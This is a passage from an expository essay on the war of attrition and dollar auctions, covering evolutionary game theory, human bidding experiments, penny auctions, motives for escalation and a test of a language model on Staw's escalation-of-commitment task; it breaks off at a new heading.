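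Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, compare two rules that a population might follow when contestants value the prize differently. The contestant with more to gain persists under the "common-sense" rule and retreats under the "paradoxical" rule. Both rules can be stable, but the paradoxical rule requires the persisting contestant to be willing to hold out for longer. If the prize is worth 100 points to one contestant and 50 to the other, the common-sense rule is stable if the first will hold out past about 38 points. The paradoxical rule is stable only if the second will hold out past 75, well above the 50 that the prize is worth to it. They also show that a population that began by ignoring the difference in values would evolve towards the common-sense rule.

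A reputation for stubbornness can decide who wins even when both players value the prize equally. Suppose there is a 5% chance that you never quit and a 1% chance that your rival never does. As the contest goes on, ordinary players drop out, so anyone who remains looks more and more likely to be stubborn. In equilibrium, the probability that you are stubborn and the probability that your rival is must reach 100% at the same moment. If yours got there first, an ordinary rival would give up at once, so an ordinary player in your position would have gained by waiting a little longer.

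You and your rival can reach certainty at the same time only if your rival quits at the start with probability 80%. Out of 100 such rivals, 80 then leave and 20 stay, one of whom is stubborn. Your rival's reputation is now 5%, the same as yours, and the contest is even from then on. A difference in reputation of only 4 percentage points therefore wins you the prize immediately in four contests out of five. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) shows more generally that a small chance of meeting an animal too enraged to give up can reduce many equilibria to one.

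A convention can settle a contest even when the players don't differ in strength or in how much they value the prize. Maynard Smith imagines a population in which the first to arrive keeps a prize worth 100. First arrivals are prepared to fight to, say, 120, and latecomers leave at once. A player who follows the convention and arrives first half the time averages 50 without fighting. Someone who ignored it and always outlasted everybody would gain 100 against latecomers but lose 20 against first arrivals, averaging 40. So players do better by following the convention.

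Maynard Smith's examples include young jumping spiders. When two meet, the first to see the other advances and the other retreats. In an experiment with hamadryas baboons, a male avoided conflict with another male who had already spent 15 minutes with a female. When the experimenter reversed their roles with a different female, the other male gave way. A baboon's claim therefore depended on arriving first rather than on being stronger.

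The opposite convention, under which the latecomer wins, is just as stable in Maynard Smith's model. But Bishop and colleagues point out that the displaced owner then becomes the latecomer and can return to claim the prize, so the contest may never end. Either convention also depends on the players knowing who arrived first. If both believe they did, each may spend 120 competing for a prize worth 100. Maynard Smith and Parker therefore expect escalation where contestants are unsure which role they have.

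### Copies that cannot tell themselves apart

To follow a convention, players need a label, meaning a visible difference from which each can work out which part to play. Nalebuff and Riley point out that asymmetric equilibria are impossible in a completely homogeneous population, because its members have no observable characteristic on which to base different behaviour. They consider complete homogeneity rather extreme for animals, which at least differ in age, but it is less far-fetched for software.

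Two copies of one language model with the same instructions may have no useful difference to settle which one gives way. If one holds out because it thinks its rival will probably give way, the other has the same reason to hold out. Anthropic's three copies with conflicting rewriting tasks had different instructions, but none knew of the others at the start, so they could not act on that difference.

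Copies may also do worse than the mixed equilibrium, which assumes that players choose their limits independently. If two copies chose limits with the equilibrium frequencies but always chose the same limit as each other, neither would outlast the other. Each would spend its full limit, which averages 100 points instead of 50, so together they would spend an average of 200 points on a prize worth 100. Real copies need not match this closely, since language models usually choose their words partly at random, but even a moderate tendency to pick similar limits would raise average spending.

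The owner of a shared system can often supply a label easily. Job numbers or recorded arrival times would work, provided that every agent can see them and knows whether the lower number should stay or go. Copies of one model may have an advantage because they are likely to interpret the label in the same way. Maynard Smith remarks that rational beings would settle the contest by tossing a coin. They would have to share one toss, because if each tossed its own coin in private, both might get the same result.

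### Private values

So far, both players have known what the prize is worth to each of them, but often each knows only their own value. Bishop, Cannings and Maynard Smith analysed this case in 1978. Players no longer need to choose their limits at random, because each player's value determines their limit, and players with higher values hold out longer. The contest still looks unpredictable because neither player can see the other's value.

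Suppose that each player's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The symmetric equilibrium that Nalebuff and Riley give for this case becomes, in points,

limit = −*v* − 100 ln(1 − *v*/100),

where *v* is the player's own value and ln is the natural logarithm. In a sealed all-pay auction with the same values, the equilibrium bid is *v*²/200.

| Own value | Limit in the war of attrition | Bid in the sealed all-pay auction |
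|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 81 | 32 |
| 90 | 140 | 40.5 |
| 95 | 205 | 45 |

In the equilibrium of the war of attrition, only players with values above about 80, or one in five, plan to bid more than their own value. The contest lasts beyond 100 only when both values exceed about 84, which happens 2.5% of the time. On average, the two players together spend 33 points and the prize is worth 67 to the winner. Each player therefore gains about 17 points on average, compared with nothing when values are known and equal.

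The players also learn about each other during the contest. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) write in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* that each side "screens the other by refusing to concede". When each has paid 19, all rivals with values below 50 have dropped out, and the rest are dropping out at a rate of 2% per point. By the time each has paid 81, only rivals with values above 80 are left, and the rate is 1.25%. With known values, it would have stayed at 1%. A player who keeps expecting the early rate will stay in too long.

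*An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction* (Krishna and Morgan, 1997) shows that much of this pattern holds well beyond this example. In the symmetric equilibrium, a bidder with the lowest possible estimate of the prize bids nothing, even if the prize has some value to them. As the estimate approaches the highest possible one, the most a bidder will bid before quitting a war of attrition rises without bound, although the prize's value may be finite. In the sealed all-pay auction, the bid never exceeds the value.

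Krishna and Morgan also allow the bidders' estimates to be related. For example, two petrol station owners may both value their crossroads highly because both have noticed the same new houses. An optimistic owner should then expect an optimistic rival and a longer fight. Krishna and Morgan prove that, if the estimates are not too closely related, bidders pay at least as much on average in the war of attrition as in the sealed all-pay auction. In one of their examples, payments in the war of attrition use up the bidders' entire expected gain, so private information does not always leave them with a profit.

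In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) study contests with several prizes and more players than prizes. If players stop paying when they leave, the field shrinks immediately to one more player than there are prizes. With eleven players and one prize, the nine who value the prize least leave immediately and the other two fight. If players who give up must instead keep paying until the contest ends, as firms may while an industry settles on a technical standard, each player's exit time does not depend on how many surplus rivals there are or on what they do.

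The war of attrition still has asymmetric equilibria when values are private. Nalebuff and Riley find a continuum of them, in which one recognisable class of players is aggressive and the other passive. Amann and Leininger (1996) prove that the sealed all-pay auction, by contrast, has a single equilibrium under private values. They treat the war of attrition as the limit of a family of auctions in which the winner pays a mixture of their own bid and the loser's. As long as the winner's own bid counts towards the payment, a player who threatens with a very high bid must pay part of it if they win.

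This suggests choosing among the equilibria by adding a small cost of that kind and seeing which one remains. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero prove that this is equivalent to adding a few players who never quit, though they object that such players are a strange addition to a theory about rational choice. Both methods pick out a single equilibrium only if there is an upper limit to what the prize could be worth.

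Myatt uses these methods, and also a deadline, to ask who gives way when observers expect one player to value the prize more. As the added cost, or the chance of a stubborn player, shrinks towards zero, the player whom others perceive as weaker almost always concedes at once. The players then waste little on fighting, but the prize may go to the one who values it less. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, adds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. In his 2005 examples, if the added cost or chance is more than negligible, the weaker side leaves quickly but not instantly, and players who seem almost equally strong still fight.

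## How far people escalate in experiments

Two perfect reasoners with no budget limits, bidding in steps of 5, would sometimes bid more than 100 points for a 100-point prize, though in no more than about one auction in eight. The first reports on real people described greater escalation. Shubik wrote in 1971 that a dollar could sell for considerably more than a dollar, and that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon. If two bidders pay three dollars between them, the winning bid is usually a little over $1.50, so these auctions produced individual bids above the prize's value as well as joint overspending.

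These reports are hard to interpret because Shubik didn't say how many auctions fizzled out. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) repeats his advice to wait until spirits are high, such as at the end of a wedding party. Accounts from an auctioneer who chooses when to hold the auction and describes it afterwards are a poor basis for estimating averages.

The large crowd he recommended adds a second bias. Suppose one person in ten is willing to bid past a dollar. Two people drawn at random would both be willing 1% of the time, but a room of thirty would contain at least two such people about 80% of the time, and they will be the ones still bidding at the end.

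The psychologist Allan Teger ran laboratory experiments with the dollar auction, which he described in *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980). Bidding often passed the value of the prize, as it had when people played the game at parties. But his bidders were students and the sums were small, so the experiments are a weak basis for estimating how often two ordinary strangers would escalate.

### A live auction with 1,395 people

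Ferraz and Houf formed their pairs before bidding started, which removes the bias from crowds. In February and March 2026, they recruited 1,395 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Of the 1,033 pairs, 362 were two people and 671 were a person and a computer program. Each pair played 30 rounds of the 100-point auction, in which only the player who is behind can end a round.

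The experiment also tested whether people bid differently against machines. They might do so because the machine bids differently from a person, or because they know, or think, that they are facing a machine. To separate these explanations, Ferraz and Houf varied what participants read about the opponent and, as far as they could, independently varied the actual opponent.

Participants read that they would face "a human", "an AI trained to imitate humans", "an AI trained to play optimally" or just "an AI". Others read that there was an even chance of two of these, or read only about "an opponent". They then played against a person or one of two programs. Every description was true, so nobody who read "a human" for certain faced a program. But someone who read "human or AI" could face either, and enough such combinations remained to estimate the effect of the description separately from the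 effect of the actual opponent.

Ferraz and Houf trained both programs, which were small neural networks, on about 104,000 decisions by the 206 human pairs in the first session. One learned to copy typical choices. The other gave more weight to choices that had turned out well for the player who made them, though its training also kept it close to the first program. "Optimally" therefore describes the aim of the training, and Ferraz and Houf do not claim the second program played an equilibrium.

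Each program was a network that took in the state of the bidding, the recent activity and the round number, then chose whether to continue or concede and how long to wait before acting. Neither was a language model, and neither could read instructions, reason in words or learn from the person it was playing. The results of these games are evidence about human bidders and these two networks, and can't be carried over to agents built on language models.

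### Most pairs stop early and a few go very far

The median pair had an average closing price of 50, half the value of the prize. When a round closes at 50, the loser has bid at most 45, so the two bidders together pay at most 95. At least half of the pairs therefore spent less than the prize was worth in an average round, far below Shubik's three to five dollars.

The other end of the distribution looks more like his account. In 14.2% of pairs (about 147), the closing price averaged more than 100 over the 30 rounds, and in 3.8% it averaged at least 200. These pairs exceeded the value of the prize often enough, or by enough, to pull up the average of a whole session.

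This pattern fits poorly with the equilibrium in which the bidder behind quits with probability 0.10 at every turn. If all pairs played that equilibrium afresh in each round, their closing prices would average at most 52.5, which is close to what the median pair did. But fewer than one pair in 10,000 would average above 100 over 30 rounds, and in the experiment one in seven did. The comparison is loose, because the equilibrium assumes that bidders take turns, and these players could raise again while ahead. Still, no small adjustment would explain such a large difference. Pairs seem to differ from one another in a lasting way, and an average over all of them describes neither the cautious majority nor the few who keep bidding.

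A closing price above 100 shows that the winner bid more than the prize was worth. The closing price is a less exact guide to whether the bidders overspent together, because a leader who has raised several times may be far ahead of the loser. If the winner bids 60 and the loser bids 20, the round brings in only 80 points.

Ferraz and Houf report decision counts that allow a rough check of whether bidding again after falling behind was worthwhile. People who had just fallen behind had 137,356 chances to bid again and took 116,316 of them, so they quit about 15% of the time. A last raise of 10 points for a prize of 100 breaks even if the rival quits 10% of the time. One more raise was therefore worth making, on average, against a typical human opponent who was one step behind after it.

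This can't have been true in the pairs that went furthest. A pair that averages 200 makes about 39 raises after the opening bid for each time someone quits. Even if half of these raises came from the player already in front, the player behind was quitting only about once in 20 decisions. That is too seldom for a raise of 10 points to be worthwhile, so players in these pairs must often have kept bidding at an expected loss.

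Both players finished the session with a positive balance in only 14.9% of human pairs and 5.1% of pairs with a program, or about one in twelve pairs overall. At least half of all pairs made a combined profit, so in those pairs one player usually made money while the other lost it.

Players could have earned far more by taking turns. Two players who alternated wins at a price of 5 would each have earned 1,425 points, worth £2.85 on top of a fixed fee of £2.10. Ferraz and Houf report that two people sometimes reached this kind of truce, an unspoken agreement to stop raising.

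### A human label and an optimising-machine label

When two people had read only that they faced "an opponent", the median closing price was 56.2. The table shows estimated changes from that baseline. The 95% confidence interval is the range of effects that are plausible given the data.

| Difference | Change in the median price, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Read that the opponent was or might be a human | +6.7 | +1.0 to +12.3 |
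| Read that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | −15.8 to −1.8 |
| Read that it was or might be an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | includes zero |
| Read that it was or might be "an AI" | −3.2 | includes zero |
| Faced the imitating program | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.7 |
| Faced the optimising program | −9.3 | −15.6 to −3.0 |

With the actual opponent held fixed, results under the human and optimising-machine labels differ by 15.5 points. This is a sizeable effect for a line of instructions, but even with the human label the typical price is about 63. The estimates describe the median pair, so they do not show whether a label affects how likely a runaway pair is.

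The labels had these effects even though many participants came to disbelieve them. After the last round, 78% of participants guessed that they had played against an AI. Among those told for certain that their opponent was human, which was true, 61% guessed AI. But Ferraz and Houf asked only at the end, so participants may have believed the labels while bidding. The labels did not change how quickly people answered a bid, and none of nine personal characteristics, including age, gender and risk tolerance, detectably changed the labels' effects.

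The way participants were assigned to descriptions is a weakness, because each treatment had its own session and differences between sessions could be mistaken for effects of the wording. The session in which the opponent was certain to be human ran first, because the programs needed its data, and it supplied 206 of the 549 pairs who read that a human opponent was possible. All the sessions that mentioned an optimising AI ran between 19 and 22 March. Sessions without that label ran on the same days, which gives some protection against differences in timing, but random assignment within each session would have given more protection. Ferraz and Houf preregistered their main outcome (the average closing price) and the decision to estimate effects at the median, but not the method for calculating the confidence intervals.

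### Raising while already ahead

Much of the price rise in this experiment came from bidders who were already winning, though in the usual story of the dollar auction, the loser drives the price up by refusing to quit. Raises made while ahead accounted for 54% of what the typical participant added to the price, and 65% of the total increase across all bids.

Such a raise may deter the rival, who must then add 15 points instead of 10 to retake the lead. It may also make no difference, since some rivals would have quit anyway. The median human reply took 0.68 seconds, so a few of these raises could have been accidental clicks.

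Both labels seem to have affected bidding through the raises people made while already ahead. When people read that the opponent was or might be human, they made about 0.6 more of these raises per round, and the number of bids they made while behind did not change. With the optimising-machine label, they made about 0.7 fewer, again with little change in bids made while behind. Ferraz and Houf treat this analysis as exploratory because they had not planned it in advance.

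The pattern shifts around 100, where bidders passed the value of the prize mainly by outbidding the leader when they were behind. This fits the classic account. At higher prices, leaders again raised their own bids more often. So the trap that Shubik described does appear in the data, but bidders spent a good part of the money on raising their own leading bids, which his game barely allows for. A leader can't do this one step at a time if bidders take turns or the auctioneer refuses a second bid from the leader.

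### Against the trained programs

People who played against a program escalated more at first. The median closing price in the first round was about 75, compared with 47 between two people. By the third or fourth round, prices were lower against the program, and they stayed lower. Prices fell over the 30 rounds in every group, so practice reduced escalation, at least against the same opponent.

Ferraz and Houf conclude that the lower prices against programs appear to come from the programs' side of the bidding. People's own contribution to the price hardly changed. They replied less often when behind and raised more often when ahead, which made sense because neither program ever conceded when it was only one step behind. The programs also took longer to bid, with a median delay of 1.07 seconds, which gave people more time to click twice.

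The programs had little chance to learn how to share the prize, because only 28 of the 206 pairs in their training data finished with both players ahead. Even the program that favoured successful choices had a median loss of 85 points over 30 rounds, although a few very good sessions raised its average to a gain of 171. The imitating program had a median loss of 102.

The prize was worth only 20 pence, and participants who finished with a negative balance did not have to pay it. This probably made the longest contests more common, though by how much is unclear from the results. A firm or an agent's operator who pays for every bid would face a different choice, as would a rival who could leave and do something else with the time.

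### Sealed bids and lottery contests

Laboratory economists have studied related contests for decades and usually report that people overbid. In a short review, Sheremeta also finds this to be the general result, although behaviour mostly changes in the direction theory predicts when the experimenter changes the rules or incentives. In this literature, "overbidding" means bidding more than the equilibrium amount, which is not necessarily more than the prize is worth.

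In a lottery contest between two players for 100 points, each spends 25 in equilibrium. If both spend 35, each has overbid by 40%, but together they have spent only 70 points, which is less than the prize. *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008) lists ten experiments on lottery contests. Seven found significant overbidding, two found none, and one found that people spent too little. These results establish that people waste more than theory predicts, but they alone don't establish that the players together spent more than the prize was worth, let alone that any single player did.

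In a sealed all-pay auction in which everyone knows that the prize is worth the same to all, equilibrium payments add up to the value of the prize on average. When average bids exceed the equilibrium level, the bidders together spend more than the prize is worth. Four of the five sealed-auction experiments that Hörisch and Kirchkamp list found overbidding. In one of these, reported in 2006, Uri Gneezy and Rann Smorodinsky studied groups of 4, 8 and 12 bidders over ten rounds. Larger groups paid the auctioneer more at first, but after a few rounds group size no longer made a difference, although overbidding continued.

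When many people bid, their total spending can easily exceed the value of the prize. If twelve people each bid 15 for a prize of 100, they pay 180 in total, even though each bid is far below the prize's value. The high total therefore doesn't show that each person bid irrationally.

### Less fighting than predicted

Hörisch and Kirchkamp expected the same excess in the war of attrition but found the opposite. Their 282 participants played in pairs for a prize of 100 points. In the live version, a clock showed each player's cost rising every second until one of them clicked to stop. One player might pay 3.59 points a second while the other paid 2.91, and neither knew the other's rate until the round ended.

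In the treatment with costs between 2.2 and 4.4 points a second, the equilibrium contest lasts about 14 seconds on average and costs the two players about 81 points in total. The actual contests were about a fifth shorter, and individual limits were about 18% below equilibrium. On average, the two players together therefore spent less than the prize was worth, even though the rules let them fight for as long as they liked.

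Players in Hörisch and Kirchkamp's experiments fought less than predicted from the start, and they showed no learning over 24 rounds. In most sessions they met the same partner six times in a row, which might have let them reach a truce. Hörisch and Kirchkamp tested this by giving players a new partner after every round, and found no significant difference.

Watching the cost mount on a live clock apparently made people stop sooner. When players instead typed in a limit beforehand and let the computer settle the contest, their limits were only about 8% below equilibrium, a gap that chance could explain. The two versions have the same equilibrium, so theory predicts the same behavior in both. The earlier stopping under a live clock is hard to reconcile with the idea that escalation comes mainly from getting caught up in a live contest.

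A later experiment on the sealed version had a different result. *Spite vs. risk* (Kirchkamp and Mill, 2021) studied an auction in which the higher bid wins and both players pay the lower one, which is a war of attrition with the limits fixed in advance. According to the working paper, 138 participants played 15 rounds, and in each they stated a bid for every value the prize might have to them, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The median bid was above equilibrium for values up to a fairly high level and below it for the highest values.

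Neither half of that result directly shows whether people bid more than the prize is worth to them. In equilibrium, a player who values the prize at 50 stops at 19, so a bid of 30 is too high but still well below the player's value. A player who values it at 90 should be willing to go to 140, so stopping at 110 is underbidding even though the bid exceeds the prize's value. Kirchkamp and Mill's findings on average bids also leave open whether experience reduced the deviations.

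These two experiments gave different results for the sealed war of attrition, and the reason is unclear. Hörisch and Kirchkamp varied the cost of fighting, while Kirchkamp and Mill varied the value of the prize and had people fill in a whole schedule of bids. Neither experiment produced results as lopsided as those of Ferraz and Houf, which may be partly due to the rules. When a clock runs at the same speed for both sides, nobody can raise while ahead, and the winner never pays more than the length of the contest requires. In the live auction, raises by bidders who were already ahead made up over half of what typical bidders added to the price.

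### Penny auctions, with real money

The largest body of evidence comes from people spending their own money. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2016) studied about 166,000 auctions on Swoopo, a site that sold televisions, household appliances, packages of bids and sometimes cash. Each bid in the United States cost a nonrefundable 75 cents. Bidding made that person the leader and added a little time to a countdown. Whoever led when the countdown reached zero bought the item at the final price, which rose by 0 to 15 cents with each bid. The auctioneer's average profit margin exceeded 50%.

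Augenblick compared what bidders paid in total with the Amazon price of the same item, where there was one. Together, bidders paid 51% more than the Amazon price, and the site made an estimated $26 million from the difference over four years. If the Amazon price is a fair measure of value, bidders jointly overspent. The 2,187 auctions for cash also brought in about twice the face value of the prize on average, which largely rules out the explanation that bidders valued the items above their Amazon price.

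Here too the outcomes were skewed in a way the average doesn't show. The site lost money on a slight majority of its auctions and made it back on the minority that went on for a long time. The typical contest ended early, as it did among Ferraz and Houf's pairs.

Penny auctions make heavy joint spending easier than the dollar auction does. The more detailed part of the data had about 54 bidders per auction, and anyone could join late without matching what the others had spent. If 54 people spend $3 each on a prize worth $100, they pay $162 in total, but each has risked only 3% of the prize's value. The 51% is therefore weak evidence of how many individuals spent more than the item was worth to them.

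Augenblick's data are still the best evidence in any of these studies that people keep bidding at an expected loss, because they cover enough auctions to work out what a bid was worth at each stage. In a $100 auction where the price does not rise, a 75-cent bid breaks even if it has a 0.75% chance of being the last. Early bids came close to breaking even in the great majority of auctions. Late in long auctions, a 75-cent bid returned only 18 to 24 cents on average, so bidders were paying three or four times what the chance of winning was worth, not counting the money they had already spent.

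Bidders were also less likely to leave the more they had spent. The chance of giving up after the next bid was more than 10% for someone who had placed only a few bids and below 1% for someone who had placed hundreds. Some of this difference would arise because naturally stubborn people are the ones who reach hundreds of bids, but the pattern remained when Augenblick compared the same person's behavior across different auctions. He attributes it to sunk costs, although he could not assign those costs at random. Gonçalves and Fonseca (2016), in *Learning through simultaneous play*, likewise find that bidders become less likely to drop out as they place more bids in an auction.

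Bidders improved a great deal with experience, but very slowly. A newcomer could expect to lose 60 cents of every 75-cent bid, while the most experienced bidders made a small profit. The effect of past spending nearly disappeared among people who had placed 30,000 to 60,000 bids. Few people ever came close to that number, and in about three months of detailed records, 95% of users placed 285 bids or fewer.

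A site can therefore stay profitable as long as new people keep arriving, even if everyone who keeps playing eventually learns. Swoopo's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2011, but other sites continued. By 2012 the new market leader was running nearly 17,000 auctions a week, with an estimated weekly profit of $550,000 on goods worth nearly $1.25 million.

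## Motives for bidding on, tested in people and in language models

Late in long penny auctions, people paid 75 cents for chances worth about 20 cents. One in seven of the pairs that Ferraz and Houf studied had an average closing price above the prize's value. Researchers have proposed several motives for bidding like this, and most can explain any single long contest. To tell the motives apart, an experimenter has to change something that affects one but not the others.

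Suppose again that you have bid 95 for a prize of 100 and your rival has bid 100.

| Motive | Why you raise | What should make you bid less |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Conceding would waste the 95 | Being in the same position without having paid the 95 |
| Spite | Your rival will have to pay more | A rival who bears no losses |
| Pleasure in winning | Winning is worth more to you than the 100 points | Sharing the prize in proportion to spending, so that nobody wins |
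| Competitive arousal | The contest has excited you | A pause before each bid, or a limit set beforehand |
| Saving face | Other people would see you give in | Bidding in private |
| Misjudging the rival | You think your rival is about to quit | Figures on how often rivals really quit |

Misjudging the rival is a mistake rather than a motive, but it can produce the same bids.

### How the motives change the 10% rule

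A last raise of 10 points for a 100-point prize breaks even if the rival has a 10% chance of quitting. If you enjoy winning as much as you would enjoy another 25 points, winning is in effect worth 125 points to you, and the break-even chance falls to 8%, however high the bidding has gone.

A bidder who is sensitive to sunk costs sees winning as a way to make up for what they have already bid. If winning makes up for half of it, then winning is worth 147.5 points to a bidder at 95, who will raise for a 6.8% chance of winning. At 495 against 500, the same bidder will raise for a chance of only 2.9%. Unlike a constant pleasure in winning, sensitivity to sunk costs therefore predicts that bidders will accept worse and worse bets as their own spending grows.

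For spite, take the coefficient α that Waniek and colleagues use, where α is the weight on the rival's losses and 1 − α the weight on your own points. If the rival answers your raise and you then quit, the raise has cost each of you 10 points. Raising is at least as good as conceding if the rival quits with a probability of at least

(10 − 20α)/(100 − 10α).

This is about 6% when α = 0.2. It reaches zero when α = 0.5, so raising against a rival who was certain to answer would then leave you no less satisfied.

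Misjudging the rival changes a bidder's estimate of how likely the rival is to quit, but leaves the threshold for raising at 10%. The most direct test would be to ask bidders for that estimate before each raise. A bidder who says 20% when the true rate is 2% has misjudged the rival, whereas one who says 2% and still raises must have another reason. Ferraz and Houf suggest that future experiments measure beliefs during play.

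### Sunk costs and saving face in people

Penny auctions provide the best evidence on sunk costs in actual bidding. The same person was less likely to leave an auction after spending more in it. Misjudging rivals does not readily explain this, though it could explain why late bids were such poor value, since bidders may not allow for the stubbornness of the rivals who remain.

The classic laboratory test is Barry Staw's 1976 investment experiment, which *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) describes and repeats with a language model. Participants played a financial executive who chose one of two company divisions to receive 10 million dollars for research. They then learned that the division had done well or badly, and divided another 20 million dollars between the two divisions. Other participants read that a predecessor had made the first choice. People were most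 likely to escalate when they had chosen the division themselves and it had done badly.

People gave the division more money when they had chosen it themselves, which is better evidence that they wanted to justify their choice, to themselves or to others, than of a sunk-cost effect. Researchers often cite this as a sunk-cost experiment, but the company had already spent the same 10 million in both versions, so the lost money alone can't explain the difference.

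Staw's result has replicated poorly. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which people had made the choice and received bad news, and observed no escalation. Some participants cut the failing division's funds, and others split the money about equally. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, did find that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, though neither is necessary. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2021 and a mixed one from 2022. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Responsibility for a bad choice probably makes some people persist, but the effect is too unreliable to assume in a new setting.

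In *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity*, Mattei (2026) tests saving face as a motive more directly. Across three preregistered studies, Mattei finds that people persist to protect their reputations and relationships, especially when others have also invested or when commitment signals reliability. Escalation fades when the audience or the obligation disappears. Mattei also finds that voters reward decision-makers who stay committed, so persisting with a poor project may benefit the decision-maker even if it wastes other people's money.

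The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that much so-called sunk-cost bias is not an error. It suggests that the convincing examples come mostly from organisations and probably have other causes, such as competition. This objection is somewhat persuasive for repeated auctions, where a player who refuses to concede in the first of 30 rounds may lose points in that round but teach the rival to give way later. An observer who looked only at the first round would see the behaviour that sunk-cost bias predicts.

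A language model could learn from text either to keep spending because of what it has already spent or to avoid doing so, since its training data contain many accounts of people who made this mistake and many textbook warnings against it. Saving face requires an audience, which a developer can easily supply by giving the model a job title and a reputation to protect.

### Spite and the dislike of risk

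In a war of attrition, each further point of cost falls on both players. A spiteful player dislikes paying it but is glad that the rival pays too, so the net cost feels like only 1 − 2α points. In the symmetric equilibrium, this multiplies every player's limit by

1/(1 − 2α).

With α = 0.1 and a prize known to be worth 100, players are willing to go up to 125 on average, and together they spend 125. Players who dislike risk stop sooner, because holding on puts more points at stake.

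Kirchkamp and Mill compared spite and dislike of risk as explanations for the bids in their sealed war of attrition. Players overbid at all but fairly high values of the prize, which fits spite better. But pleasure in winning would also raise bids, and so would error at low values. In equilibrium, a player who values the prize at 10 bids about half a point, so almost any mistake is an overbid. The low bids at high values are weak evidence against spite, since the equilibrium bid rises without bound as the value approaches 100.

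Hörisch and Kirchkamp's players stopped sooner than equilibrium predicts, so neither spite nor pleasure in winning can be strong enough to lengthen every contest. The effects of the opponent labels in the live auction are also some evidence against a simple account based on spite. If people bid mainly to hurt another person, they should bid less against any kind of machine, but Ferraz and Houf found a detectable reduction only when they described the machine as trained to play optimally. They suggest that a possible human opponent arouses a competitive motive, whereas pushing an optimal player seems futile.

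An agent can behave spitefully without feeling any ill will, for example if its developer tells it to finish as far ahead of the rival as possible. An agent that maximises the difference between the two scores gives equal weight to gaining a point and to the rival losing one, which is the case α = 0.5. It therefore has no reason to avoid a raise that lowers both scores by the same amount. Rankings and head-to-head tournaments could easily create this objective, even if the operator cares only about the agent's own points.

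### Pleasure in winning and auction fever

Auctioning a prize worth nothing can isolate pleasure in winning, because a bidder who wants only points should not bid. The penny auctions test this less directly. If winning had given bidders a constant amount of pleasure, early and late bids would have been equally poor value, but the late ones were much worse. Pleasure could explain this only if winning became more enjoyable as the auction went on, which would be hard to distinguish from a sunk-cost effect. A language model can act similarly without enjoying anything, because an instruction to "win the auction" gives winning a value that an instruction to "earn as many points as possible" does not.

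Competitive arousal means excitement that impairs a bidder's judgement. A charity sale of decorated fibreglass cows in Chicago prompted much of the research. The 65 cows in the live auction sold for an average of $32,300, nearly eight times their average estimate, and the 75 sold online averaged $18,051, between five and six times their average estimate. Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making*, studied live and Internet auctions and proposed that rivalry, time pressure and an audience excite bidders. The larger markup in the live auction fits this idea, but the estimates may have been too low, and some buyers probably wanted to give generously to charity. Only the winner paid, so bidders had no need to keep bidding to avoid paying for a losing bid.

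Adam, Krämer and Müller (2015) ran two laboratory experiments on retail auctions in *Auction Fever! How Time Pressure and Social Competition Affect Bidders' Arousal*. They took physiological measurements so that they did not have to infer excitement from the bids. Such an inference can easily become circular, because the high bids that arousal is supposed to explain are also the evidence for it.

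Ferraz and Houf found no sign that a quick bid from a rival makes people more likely to answer, as it should if a fast exchange of bids excites them. The people they tested were playing a human but had read only that they faced "an opponent". When the rival's bid was faster by one standard deviation, the chance of continuing changed by −0.2 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.1 to 0.7. This is evidence against one simple form of the theory that excitement keeps people bidding, though Ferraz and Houf did not measure arousal. Hörisch and Kirchkamp's result fits the theory even less well, since their players stopped sooner with a live clock than with a limit typed in beforehand.

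A language model has no pulse for competition to raise, and a countdown can affect it only if the software reports the time. It might still have learned to associate descriptions of rivalry with aggressive choices. Of the six motives, misjudging the rival is the easiest for a model to share, because it requires only a wrong estimate. A model may base its first estimate on human behaviour and then face an opponent that quits much less often than people do.

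### Staw's task with a language model

Barkett and colleagues ran 6,500 trials on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. Their first study followed Staw's design, with 500 trials in each of four conditions. The table shows how much of the 20 million dollars the model gave, on average, to the division that had received the earlier investment.

| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
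|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model therefore cut funding most sharply in the condition where Staw's participants were most likely to escalate. In the 500 trials where its own choice had failed, it never gave the failing division more than 8 million. Barkett and colleagues call this rational divestment.

The conditions differed slightly from those of the human experiment. Staw's participants wrote their names on the case materials to reinforce their responsibility. Barkett and colleagues instead told the model that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement, which may have made it more likely to cut its losses. The model may also have recognised the experiment, which is famous. Bose (2026) points out in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* that training data describe the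 classic psychology experiments in detail, including their expected results.

The second study should not count as evidence for or against escalation, because its measure is unclear. The model acted as an adviser to a vice president who proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to switch. Barkett and colleagues report these rates of "support for escalation":

| Earlier results | The vice president wants to reinvest | The vice president wants to switch |
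|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Bad | 0% | 12.6% |

If the figures mean agreement with the vice president, the model usually supported abandoning a successful division and seldom supported leaving a failing one. If they mean support for reinvesting, the model nearly always opposed reinvesting in a successful division when the vice president favoured it, but usually supported it when the vice president did not. If they mean disagreement with the vice president, three of the four figures make sense, but the model always agreed to put more money into a failing division. The model's advice is not consistently sensible under any of these readings, and the last reading would contradict the first study.

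### Deliberation between two agents

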